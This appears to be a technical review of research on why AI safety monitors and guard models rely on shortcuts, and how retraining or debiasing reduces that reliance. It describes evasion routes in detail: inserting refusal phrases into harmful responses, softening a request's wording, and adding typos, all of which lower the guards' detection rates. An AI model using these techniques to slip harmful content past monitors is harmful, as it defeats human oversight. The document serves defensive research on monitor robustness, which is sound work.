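### Refusal phrases in text monitors

Text monitors that judge a model's responses can learn that refusal phrases mean a response is safe. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang et al., 2026) traced this to the training data. Dataset builders often collect safe responses from models that refuse harmful requests and harmful responses from models that don't. WildGuardMix, the training set for the guard WildGuard, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, none labeled "harmful".

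Feng and colleagues inserted phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request" at the start of otherwise unchanged harmful responses. In one test set, at least one of three such phrases changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless for 37.7% of all harmful responses, more than half of those WildGuard had originally caught. Three unrelated sentences, such as a statement about the capital of France, changed the verdict in this way for only 0.7%.

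Adding the full sentence changed 21.4% of verdicts, while adding "I cannot" changed 4.6% and "fulfill your request" changed none, so single words don't explain the effect. Two guards trained on more varied safe responses, including explanations of harm and offers of other help, were hardly more sensitive to refusal phrases than to unrelated sentences. Those guards differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that more varied training data can prevent the shortcut.

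To reduce existing guards' mistakes on responses with refusal phrases, Feng and colleagues searched for the components responsible. They gave each attention head and each neuron in the guard's feed-forward layers an on-off gate and kept the guard's weights fixed. They trained the gates so that the components left on reproduced the guard's correct verdicts, while those switched off would have reproduced these mistakes. A penalty kept the number switched off small. The training examples included 300 of the mistakes, along with ordinary refusals and answers to preserve normal behaviour.

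The table gives results for seven guards. The false-positive rates follow from the paper's recall and F1 scores (F1 combines precision and recall).

| Guard | Verdicts changed, before | Verdicts changed, after | False positives, before | False positives, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 11.7% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 8.5% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
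| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 0.4% | 5.6% | 11.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 5.1% |

On average, the share of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. It also fell when the phrases came in the middle or at the end of a response, although the training examples had them only at the start. For the two Llama Guards, some of the improvement may come from flagging more responses overall, since their false-positive rates more than doubled. The result for Qwen3Guard 8B is stronger evidence that masking can reduce reliance on the shortcut itself, because its false-positive rate barely changed. A comparison at equal false-positive rates would separate this reduction from the effect of flagging more responses.

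The five guards that also report whether a response is a refusal still recognized nearly all real refusals, with average recall falling from 98.9% to 96.9%. WildGuard's recall fell the most, from 98.0% to 93.1%. The share of harmful responses that these guards mistook for refusals when a refusal phrase was inserted fell from 25.3% to 7.7%.

The result depends on which components are switched off. When Feng and colleagues switched off only neurons in WildGuard, refusal phrases at the start no longer changed any verdicts, but the guard's recall on harmful responses fell from 67% to 30%. When they switched off only attention heads, recall held up, but the phrases still changed 16% of verdicts. Switching off both, 0.5% of heads and 8.6% of neurons, gave the result in the table.

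## Does training on rewritten examples teach a monitor to ignore wording?

Training on rewritten examples can teach a text monitor to ignore a style of wording if the style appears in both harmful and harmless examples. If it appears in only one of the two, the monitor tends to learn the style as a new shortcut. There is much less evidence on activation probes, though retraining one on text with typing errors recovered most of the recall it had lost because of those errors.

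### Two kinds of rewriting

Some edits to training examples change the label but keep most of the wording, such as turning a request for help deploying malware into one for help analysing it. Others, such as paraphrases, change the wording but keep the label. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, point out that paraphrases make a model less sensitive to differences that don't affect the label, while label-changing edits make it more sensitive to differences that do.

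Either kind of rewrite can break the link between cue and label in the toy data. Suppose each of the 1,000 requests gets a copy that reverses the intent but keeps any harm words and adds none. The cue then agrees with the label in 90% of the originals and 10% of the copies, or 50% overall, so the best classifier gives it no weight. Copies that keep the intent but add a missing harm word or remove an existing one have the same effect. Ordinary paraphrases only weaken the link. If half of them contained a harm word regardless of label, the cue would still agree with the label in 70% of the enlarged dataset and get a weight of 0.85, compared with 1.39 for meaning.

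### Edits that flip the label

Counterfactual augmentation means adding training examples that have been edited to flip their labels. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and negative ones into positive ones, changing no more than necessary. A linear classifier trained on about 1,700 original reviews correctly classified 80% of other original reviews but only 51% of revised ones. Adding the revised versions to its training data raised these figures to 84% and 87%. Words such as "romantic" and "horror", which the workers had no reason to change, stopped predicting the label.

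BERT depended less on such words to begin with, but it also benefited. The table compares two versions of BERT, each trained on 3,400 reviews.

| Test data | Trained on originals only | Trained on originals and revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Revised film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

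The Amazon, Twitter and Yelp results are the best evidence, because a model can do well on revised film reviews by learning the workers' editing habits. BERT could tell original reviews from revised ones with 77% accuracy, so the revisions left traces of those habits.

Results on language inference were worse. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared 8,300 examples that included Kaushik's revisions with 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. Models trained on the two sets did about equally well on MultiNLI. Adding the revisions to the 1,700 examples they came from helped, but so did adding the same number of new, unedited examples. Minimal edits also repeat a lot of text, so the augmented set had only 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

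On examples with a misleading negation word, training on the augmented set gave worse results than training on just the 1,700 originals. Joshi and He found that the editing had raised the share of sentences with a negation word that were labelled "contradiction", which probably explains the result. This strengthened the shortcut that the researchers hoped to remove. On MultiNLI examples in which negation misleads, accuracy was 55.7% with augmented data and 63.3% with ordinary data.

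Joshi and He's other explanation is that editors change only some of the features that matter. Suppose the editors of a safety dataset always make a harmful request harmless by changing its stated purpose, but never what it asks for. The thing requested then appears equally often under both labels, so the monitor learns to ignore it, just as it learns to ignore harm words. The monitor relies only on the stated purpose, which an attacker can easily invent. Joshi and He proved that, in a simple linear model, such incomplete editing is worse than no editing when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the reliable signal.

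The same problem appeared in SNLI. A model trained on pairs that differed only by inserted words was right on 79% of new insertions but 55% of negations, while a model trained on ordinary data was right on 69% of negations. With the amount of data held constant, accuracy on MultiNLI rose as the training set covered more types of edit. Augmentation also helped less when the starting model was stronger. It raised BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI from 59.7% to 60.2%, but lowered that of RoBERTa, a better-trained model, from 73.8% to 70.0%. This is a reason to doubt that augmentation would help modern guards, which start from far stronger models.

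Language models now write such pairs on a much larger scale. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open guard for requests, divided harm into 2,940 subcategories and generated harmless counterparts that kept the topic and vocabulary but changed the intent. The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, had the best average F1 score of the open guards in the paper's tests on seven benchmarks, with a false-positive rate of 4.3%. Those tests compared complete guards with different training data, so they don't show how much the pairs contributed. Model-written pairs can also contain new cues, as Schwarz's matched pairs did.

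### Which invariance to train for

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave a formal definition of ignoring wording. Let z be an attribute that should not affect the verdict, such as tone, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been with that value of the attribute. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

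A developer usually has only one version of each text, so Veitch and colleagues derived conditions that a developer can check on ordinary data labelled for the attribute. The condition that applies depends on how the data arose.

If people write texts to fit a label, as MultiNLI's annotators did, an invariant classifier's scores are independent of the attribute within each label. If people label existing texts, as readers do when they vote a review helpful, and some outside factor influences both the attribute and the label, the scores are independent of the attribute overall. If the attribute and label are linked instead because of which texts entered the dataset, and the attribute has no real bearing on the label, the scores are again independent of the attribute within each label.

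These conditions conflict in the toy data. A monitor that uses meaning alone flags 80% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, whether or not they contain a harm word, so it meets the within-label condition. But it flags 74% of all requests that contain a harm word and 26% of those that don't, so it fails the overall condition. Training for overall independence would penalise this monitor, even though it ignores wording as intended. A linear monitor trained this way would end up with the same score that erasure produced on unbalanced data. In that score, harm words count as evidence that a request is harmless.

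The within-label condition is probably the right one for most monitor data. When a developer prompts a language model to write harmful and harmless requests, the label comes before the text. When people label collected requests, the link between harm words and harm depends heavily on which requests the developer collected.

Veitch and colleagues trained BERT with a penalty for violating one of two conditions, one applied within each label and the other applied overall. On Amazon reviews with an artificial cue, the within-label penalty left 1.4% of predictions dependent on the cue. The best result with the overall penalty was 2.8%, and that penalty reduced accuracy. In a task where the product's category influenced the text, the model was more sensitive to swapped adjectives with the overall penalty than with no penalty. On MultiNLI, only the within-label penalty raised worst-group accuracy.

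A monitor can meet the condition without being invariant, because the condition applies to score distributions rather than individual texts. Ignoring a single word is also sometimes the wrong goal. XSTest's contrast between killing a Python process and killing a person depends on one noun, and a monitor should react to it. Directness is a better candidate for invariance, since a writer can make the same request more or less openly.

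### One request at three levels of directness

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested whether monitors ignore how directly a request is worded. The study took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and used a language model to write two variants of each, so that every set had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version, one of which was the original. Language models then checked in two passes that every version asked for the same thing. Two people also checked a sample of 100 sets and found the intent unchanged in 97% and 100% of them. They usually agreed on which version was the least direct, but often could not tell the direct version from the blunt one.

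Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma 4, an open language model from Google with 31 billion parameters. Gemma gave at least one compliant answer to 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer form. For 297 of these, two automated graders both judged at least one answer harmful as a response to the original request, so the softer wording had not turned them into harmless questions.

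The study then ran four text guards and three monitors that read Gemma's activations. One of these monitors, Latent Guard, compares a request's activations with the average activations for known harmful and known harmless requests. The study set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary WildChat prompts.

| Monitor | Flagged, indirect | Flagged, direct | Flagged, blunt | Recall on indirect requests Gemma answered |
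|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 72% | 87% | 24% |

Every monitor flagged fewer requests as the wording softened. The last column matters most in practice, because catching a request that the model would have refused adds little protection. All seven monitors did worse on the indirect requests Gemma answered than on those it refused. Across the four guards combined, this gap appeared in every category of harm, which counts against the explanation that Gemma mainly answered the milder requests. AUROC again made the monitors look better, with most scoring above 0.8 even on indirect requests.

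Combining monitors barely helped. When either monitor in a pair could flag a request and the pair's total false-positive rate was held at 1%, no pair beat the best single monitor.

The versions differed in length and framing as well as directness. Indirect requests had a median length of 46 tokens, compared with 20 for direct and 32 for blunt ones, and some used a fictional or hypothetical frame. Length alone can't explain the pattern, because blunt requests were longer than direct ones and were flagged more often. But "directness" here covers several features, and the study doesn't show which of them affects monitors most.

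### Steering a guard's verdict

The flag rates show that verdicts change with wording. Karne used a steering test to see whether changing only the guard's internal representation of directness would have the same effect. For half the requests, the study measured how Qwen3Guard's activations changed from the indirect version to the blunt one. It then added a change in that average direction while the guard processed indirect requests from the other half, leaving their text alone:

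h′ = h + α · s · e

Here h is the activation at one token and layer, e is the average direction of the change, scaled to length 1, and s is the average size of the change. Setting α = 1 moves the activations as far as they typically move between the indirect and blunt versions. Karne applied this shift at every token of the prompt in eight layers.

The table gives the share of requests flagged, counting only indirect requests that Gemma had answered.

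| Direction added | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect to blunt, harmful requests | 26% | 57% | 91% | 100% |
| Same, with the harm direction removed | 26% | 40% | 57% | 85% |
| Indirect to blunt, harmless requests | 26% | 47% | 70% | 96% |
| Random | 26% | 28% | 28% | 26% |

The third row is the most informative because Karne computed that direction from three versions of 450 harmless prompts, so it can't have come from differences in harmful content. Adding it still made the guard flag nearly everything. Adding the random direction had almost no effect, so the result isn't a general reaction to disturbed activations.

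The second row is weaker evidence than it looks. The "harm direction" is the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and removing it can leave plenty of information about harm elsewhere in the activations. The test also covers only one guard. It shows that a shift towards bluntness is enough to change that guard's verdict, but natural rewording may also lower scores in other ways.

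### Fine-tuning a guard on the rewrites

Karne next fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and kept 197 for testing. Gemma had answered 105 of the test requests in their indirect form. The arms of the experiment differed mainly in which wordings appeared among the harmful and harmless training examples. Some added 1,350 hard negatives (safe prompts that sound harmful) from OR-Bench. After training, Karne reset every guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary prompts.

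In the table, "ladder" means that the training data had all three levels of directness. The last column averages recall over 24 harmful test sets from other benchmarks.

| Harmful examples | Harmless examples | Recall, indirect requests | False positives, indirect text | False positives, XSTest | Recall, other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched guard) | None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
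| Original wording | Ordinary prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Original wording | Ordinary prompts and OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Ladder | Ordinary prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Ladder | Ladder | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| Ladder | Ladder and OR-Bench | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Ladder | Ladder and harm-word ladder | 90% | 1.3% | 6.8% | 53% |
| Ladder | Same, with distillation | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

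Rewriting only the harmful requests gave the highest recall, but the guard then flagged 16% of indirectly worded harmless prompts. Replacing the ordinary harmless prompts with a harmless ladder removed nearly all of those false alarms but lowered recall by 9 points. Llama Guard 3 showed the same pattern. Its false positive rate on indirect text rose from 0.5% to 38% with only the harmful ladder and fell to 1.3% with both ladders.

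The gain also held at stricter thresholds. With thresholds set to flag 0.1% of ordinary prompts, the untouched guard caught almost none of the indirect requests, and the guard trained on both ladders caught 47%. Loosening the untouched guard's threshold was a poor substitute for training, since that guard caught only 68% when it flagged 10% of ordinary prompts.

Fine-tuning on harmful requests made the guard raise more false alarms on harm words, however the requests were worded. To counter this, Karne wrote a second harmless ladder from 450 safe requests that contain harm words. The last arm also used distillation, which penalised the guard when its verdict probabilities on harmless training examples differed from those of the untouched guard. Together these changes cut the false positive rate on XSTest from 9.4% to 4.8%, still above the untouched guard's 0.4%. On Llama Guard 3 they cut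 the rate from 30% to 13%. Recall on persuasive requests, such as those that appeal to authority, fell from 36% to 23% on Qwen3Guard.

The 89% recall probably overstates how well the method would work on other people's indirect requests. The same language model wrote the training and test rewrites, all single-turn and in English. Recall rose by 11 points on the other test sets, compared with 65 on this one. The harmless ladder also came from ordinary WildChat prompts, which are mostly about different subjects from the harmful requests. A guard trained on this data can therefore learn to ignore directness and still rely on topic. Testing it on matched pairs like Schwarz's, where topic doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, would show how much it relies on topic.

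Karne didn't retrain any activation probe. This matters because fine-tuning changed the guard's internal representation, whereas a probe would have to find a direction in the model's existing activations that separates harm from directness. Before training, 13% of the answered indirect requests lay above a 1% threshold on the guard's harm direction. After training on both ladders, 95% did, though this count included requests from the training set.

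### When a style appears under only one label

According to Karne, these results occur because a style of wording becomes a shortcut if it appears under only one label in the training data. The toy data show why that should happen. Ignoring harm words, if 5% of harmful and 5% of harmless requests are indirect, adding an indirect copy of every harmful request raises the harmful figure to 52.5% but leaves the harmless figure at 5%. With the classes rebalanced, indirect phrasing raises the log-odds of harm by ln(52.5/5) = 2.35. A harmful-looking meaning adds only 1.39, so the best classifier will flag an indirect request even if its meaning looks harmless.

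Adding indirect copies of the harmless requests instead gives indirect phrasing a weight of −2.35, enough for the monitor to classify a harmful-looking request as harmless. The weight is zero when indirect copies of both harmful and harmless requests are added.

The results from Karne's training arms follow this pattern closely. The comparison between ordinary harmless prompts and the harmless ladder is especially well controlled because both arms used the same harmful examples and the same number of harmless ones. The rule also explains how adding hard negatives could make a guard much worse at catching harmful requests. OR-Bench prompts tend to be indirect and close to harmful topics, and all of those added were labelled safe. With no indirect harmful requests to balance them, the guard's recall on such requests fell from 42% to 4%.

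Other results fit the rule less well. When Karne added OR-Bench to the two ladders, indirect phrasing appeared under both labels, and recall on the study's own indirect requests stayed at 91%. But recall on persuasive requests from another benchmark fell from 36% to 4%. The guard seems to have distinguished between kinds of indirect phrasing and classified the kind found in OR-Bench as safe. A "style" can therefore be much narrower than a developer expects, and developers can't tell from the rule in advance how finely to divide styles.

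Balancing harm words across both labels was not enough either. In the harm-word ladder, it reduced XSTest false positives only from 9.4% to 6.8%, and a version with more than three times as many harm-word requests did no better. In another arm, every harmless example was a request with harm words. That nearly eliminated false positives on XSTest, but the guard scored 7–11% of ordinary prompts near 1. Resetting the threshold to compensate cut recall on indirect requests to 40%. A harmless training set therefore has to include ordinary text as well as hard negatives.

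The refusal shortcut that Feng and colleagues traced to WildGuardMix separately supports the rule. They also found it in guards trained on a second dataset, where 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled harmful, so a style that appears almost entirely under one label can also be a problem. For every guard trained on either dataset, refusal phrases changed verdicts at least 10 percentage points more often than unrelated sentences did. For guards trained on Aegis 2.0, the difference was at most 1.4 points. The Aegis 2.0 team had added 5,200 safe responses that did more than refuse. This made refusal a less typical sign of safety without putting refusal phrases under the harmful label, so there may be more than one way to weaken such a cue.

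### Training for consistent scores

A developer can also use paraphrases without labels, by training a guard to give all versions of a text the same score. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, did this for guards that judge responses. A language model paraphrased each response, and the guard scored the resulting set. Training then minimised the average distance between those scores and a shared target:

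loss = (1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂|

Here pᵢ is the probability of "safe" that the guard gives version i, and p̂ is the target for the whole set.

The choice of target matters because a guard can be perfectly consistent by labeling everything safe. Using the mean score as the target pushed guards toward doing this and lowered their accuracy. Pinneri and Louizos instead chose the target based on how the scores were spread. If most versions score low and a few score much higher, the target is the 25th percentile. For scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90, that is 0.15, while the mean is 0.39. If a few versions score much lower than the rest, the target is the 75th percentile. For evenly spread scores, it is slightly below the middle.

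Before training, 36–75% of the responses that a guard confidently rated unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. After training, the share of responses whose verdict changed under paraphrase fell from 28–51% to 7–25% across six guards, averaged over responses rated confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe. Accuracy on a separate human-labelled benchmark changed by −0.1 to +3.3 points.

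For styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk, verdicts on responses rated confidently unsafe became more stable in all six guards, but those on responses rated confidently safe became less stable in three.

The method also depends on paraphrases that preserve meaning. One small model both wrote and checked the paraphrases, and the set included "They should go back to their own country" as a version of a neutral sentence about returning to a national jurisdiction. Training the guard to score the two sentences equally would teach it to ignore a difference in hostility.

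Training a guard to give consistent verdicts doesn't teach it which verdict is right. Before any further training, Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of Karne's blunt requests and 40% of the indirect ones. A guard could become consistent by flagging both versions of a request or neither. Labels show which verdict is correct, so a developer who has them would do better to combine consistency training with training on labels.

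### Training probes on text with typos

Typing errors also change a message's wording without changing its label. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested how they affect a linear probe that reads Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last token of the user's message. They trained the probe on clean text from 29 datasets, then added about three small errors to each test message, such as a mistyped letter or a full stop in place of a question mark. Recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. A small neural network reading the same token lost just as much recall, so the drop was not due to the probe being linear.

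Retraining the probe on messages with random combinations of errors raised recall on the damaged text to 93.8% without reducing performance on clean text. This recovered about 70% of the lost recall. Both harmful and harmless messages contained errors, so the probe could not learn to treat errors as a sign of either.

Changing where the probe reads worked even better. A typo rotates the activation at its own token by roughly 43–56°, but the effect falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. David and colleagues therefore added a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens after the message, trained the probe to read at the end of it, and removed the suffix before the model answered. With this change, recall on damaged text was 98.7%. Probes that combined scores from the whole message also lost at most half a point to these errors, though they lost more when every second word had a typo.

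Moving the probe along the text is less likely to help with directness than with typos, because directness runs through a whole request, while a typo affects activations mainly near one token. Unfamiliar data reduced this probe's performance far more than typos did. On datasets left out of training, its recall at 1% FPR was 39% on clean text and 47% with the suffix.

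## Does training against a keyword-only model help?

Training against a keyword-only model can make a classifier rely less on a known cue if the keyword-only model learns little besides that cue. In language inference and fact checking, it raised accuracy by up to about 10 points on test sets where the cue misleads. In toxic tweet detection, it cut false alarms on swear words by about a third but lowered overall accuracy by 4 points. No one appears to have published a test on a modern guard model or an activation probe.

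### Product of experts

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, train two models in turn. The first is a bias-only model, which sees only the cue, for example as a count of harm words. The second is the main model, which sees the whole text. While the main model trains, its loss depends on a combined prediction:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

Here p is the main model's probability for each label, and b is the bias-only model's. Adding their logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and softmax rescales the products to sum to 1. Training updates only the main model, and the developer discards the bias-only model afterwards.

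Clark and colleagues justify the product with Bayes' rule. If the cue and the rest of the text are independent given the label, then

P(label | text) ∝ P(label | rest) · P(label | cue) / P(label)

When the labels are balanced, the last factor is constant. The bias-only model supplies P(label | cue), so the best way for the main model to complete the product is to learn P(label | rest).

The gradient shows how this happens. With two labels, the combined log-odds of harm are m + c, where m is the main model's score and c is the bias-only model's. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to m is

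σ(m + c) − y

where y is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one. If the cue already points strongly to the right label, σ(m + c) is close to y and the example barely changes the main model. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, describe the two extremes. When the bias-only model predicts an example perfectly, the gradient vanishes. When it gives every label the same probability, the gradient is the same as in ordinary training.

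### The worked example

In the toy data, a bias-only model that uses only harm words scores each request +2.20 or −2.20. If the main model starts at zero, the combined prediction gives the correct label a probability of 90% for the 900 requests where the cue is right and 10% for the 100 where it is wrong. The derivatives therefore have sizes 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 0.5 for every request in ordinary training. Since 900 × 0.1 equals 100 × 0.9, the two sets' effects on the main model's cue weight cancel, and it stays at zero. The weight on meaning grows because meaning agrees with the label in 80% of each set.

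The main model's weight on meaning stops at exactly 1.39. The best combined score is 2.20 × cue + 1.39 × meaning, and the bias-only model already supplies the cue term. Used without the bias-only model, the main model is then right 80% of the time in every group.

This result requires the bias-only model to be well calibrated. Suppose it counts each harm word twice, once as a single word and once as part of a phrase, giving a score of ±4.39. The main model will then learn a cue weight of −2.20 to correct the excess. The bias-only model is removed after training but the correction remains, so the main model treats harm words as evidence that a request is harmless.

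A bias-only model that also picks up meaning causes a different problem. Suppose that in half of the requests, the vocabulary gives the same information as the meaning feature, and the bias-only model learns this. The main model then has nothing to add for those requests and scores them at zero. It still uses meaning in the other half, but its overall accuracy falls from 80% to 65%, and its AUROC from 0.80 to about 0.73. If the vocabulary gave this information in every request, the main model would learn nothing.

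He, Zha and Wang saw something similar on SNLI. When they trained BERT against a bias-only model that read just the second sentence of each pair, its accuracy fell from 90.8% to 89.8%. When the bias-only model read the words of both sentences without their order, BERT's accuracy fell to 84.7%, and that of two weaker networks fell from 85–88% to about 62%. They point out that a bag of words doesn't give a sentence's exact meaning but still narrows down what it could mean.

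### Three variants

Debiased focal loss, from Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, weights each example directly:

loss = −(1 − b_y)^γ · log p_y

Here b_y and p_y are the probabilities that the bias-only and main models give the correct label, and γ sets how sharply the weight falls. In the toy data, γ = 1 gives weights of 0.1 and 0.9, which balances the groups exactly. The default of γ = 2 gives 0.01 and 0.81. The 100 requests where the cue is wrong then have nine times the total weight of the other 900, so the best classifier gives the cue a coefficient of −2.20.

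Clark and colleagues' own variant, the learned mixing weight, lets the main model decide how far to trust the bias-only model on each text:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) · log b)

The main model computes the factor g(x), which is always positive, from its last layer. The factor helps when the text shows whether the cue is reliable. In one test, Clark and colleagues added a token to MultiNLI sentences that usually revealed the label, and a marker showing when the token was random. Only the main model received the marker. With the plain product, the main model learned to cancel the bias-only model's prediction in the random cases, giving the label named by the token a probability of 22.5% when it should have been 33%. With learned mixing, the probability was 34.5%, and accuracy on data with random tokens rose from 71.9% to 75.8%.

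Learned mixing can also undo the debiasing. In the toy data, any constant g fits equally well if the main model's cue weight is 2.20 × (1 − g). Setting g = 0 gives ordinary training, and g = 1 gives a product of experts. Clark and colleagues found that g sometimes fell close to zero, so they added a penalty on the entropy of the bias-only part, which pushes g up. But nothing in the toy objective keeps g from rising past 1, and at g = 2 the cue weight is −2.20. Clark and colleagues also chose the penalty's strength using the test data, so their results with it are probably optimistic.

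Confidence regularisation comes from Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*. It starts with a teacher, a model trained in the ordinary way, and softens the teacher's probabilities t on examples that the cue solves:

targetⱼ ∝ tⱼ^(1 − β)

Here β is the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. As β approaches 1, the target approaches equal probabilities for all labels. A new model then trains on these targets, so it still learns something from every example.

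The table gives the exact optimum for each method in the toy data.

| Method | Cue weight | Meaning weight | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.20 | 1.39 | 90% | 0% |
| Product of experts | 0 | 1.39 | 80% | 80% |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 1 | 0 | 1.39 | 80% | 80% |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | −2.20 | 1.39 | 10% | 0% |
| Confidence regularisation | 0.34 | 0.06 | 90% | 0% |

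Confidence regularisation changes no verdicts here, because softening the teacher's probabilities never changes which label is most likely. It also doesn't change how the requests rank, so recall at a fixed false-positive rate stays the same. Any benefit must come from how the softer targets affect a network's behaviour on text unlike its training data.

### Results on language inference and fact checking

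The standard tests date from 2019 and 2020. HANS contains sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses only words from the first. Models trained on MultiNLI tend to conclude that the second sentence follows from the first even when it doesn't, as with "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". In FEVER, the task is to judge whether evidence supports a claim, but models often guess from the claim's wording. FEVER-Symmetric pairs each claim with evidence for and against it, so models can't infer the answer from the claim alone.

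All the models in the table are versions of BERT. MultiNLI and FEVER are the original tasks, while HANS and FEVER-Symmetric are the tests where the cue misleads.

| Study | Method | MultiNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | ERM | 84.5% | 61.9% | 86.0% | 56.5% |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Product of experts | 84.2% | 66.3% | 86.5% | 66.3% |
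| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Debiased focal loss | 84.0% | 69.3% | 83.1% | 64.0% |
| Utama and colleagues | ERM | 84.3% | 61.1% | 85.8% | 57.9% |
| Utama and colleagues | Confidence regularisation | 84.3% | 69.1% | 86.4% | 60.5% |

The gains vary between studies. When Utama and colleagues ran product of experts on FEVER five times, it added 3.8 points on the symmetric set, not 9.8, and cost 2.5 points on the original task. In Clark and colleagues' tests with BERT, weighting each example by 1 − b_y did better on HANS (69.2%) than product of experts (67.9%) or learned mixing (64.0%, or 66.2% with the entropy penalty). Weighting and product of experts both lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by about a point. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that the cue can become easier to extract from a model's internal representations even when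 the model's output relies on it less.

On the original task, the main model loses accuracy mostly on examples that the cue solves, because training did little to make it learn them. Utama and colleagues could restore this accuracy by adding the bias-only model back at test time, but performance on HANS then became poor again.

The trade-off is worse when the cue alone can classify most of the training data, as it often can for monitors. In a dataset of question pairs from Quora, word overlap was enough to classify almost 80% of the training examples as duplicates or non-duplicates. On PAWS, a test set of pairs with high overlap, ERM recognised 96.9% of duplicates but only 9.8% of non-duplicates. Product of experts recognised 71.0% of duplicates and 49.9% of non-duplicates, while confidence regularisation recognised 91.0% and 19.8%. With 2,500 PAWS examples added to the training data, overall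 accuracy reached 71.6% for ERM and 77.1% for confidence regularisation, so confidence regularisation still helped when the training data included some pairs that overlap couldn't classify.

Each bias-only model protects only against the cue it has learned. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that training against the wording of the second sentence slightly lowered accuracy on HANS, where the cue is word overlap. Using a separate bias-only model for each cue improved results on both tests.

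### Toxic tweets

Detecting toxic language is the older task closest to safety monitoring. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, trained RoBERTa on 86,000 tweets, of which 32,000 were toxic. They used learned mixing with a bias-only model that counted words from a list. One version of the list had only swear words that don't refer to a social group, and the other also had slurs and neutral mentions of minority identities.

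| Model | Accuracy, all tweets | False positives, swear words | False positives, neutral identity mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.2% | 64.7% | 10.2% |
| Trained against swear words | 89.7% | 43.7% | 14.0% |
| Trained against the full list | 90.4% | 44.6% | 11.2% |

Both debiased models still wrongly flagged more than 40% of harmless tweets with swear words, and neither reduced false alarms on neutral identity mentions. Adding the bias-only model back at test time restored accuracy to about 94%, so the drop in accuracy came from withholding the cue rather than from failed training. Some of the drop may not be a real loss, because the test labels contain many errors and annotators may have reacted to the same words. On a separate test whose toxic sentences contain almost no swear words, both debiased models did better than an ordinarily trained model, but still poorly.

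Zhou and colleagues also tried a dataset whose creators had found tweets by searching for hate-speech terms. False positives on swear words rose from 63.6% to 72.7%. These percentages are consistent with 7 and 8 errors among 11 harmless tweets, so the increase is weak evidence that the method made things worse. The result does show how few counterexamples a keyword search can leave in a dataset.

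For a different cue, African American English, correcting labels worked better than learned mixing with a dialect-only model. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite tweets in this dialect that were labelled toxic as white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewrite harmless, they relabelled the original as non-toxic, which changed 954 of 8,260 labels. After retraining, false positives on tweets in the dialect fell from 16.8% to 12.7%. Learned mixing reduced them only to 16.1%. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the new labels and agreed with 84% on average. This procedure wouldn't work for harm words, because replacing one often changes what the text means.

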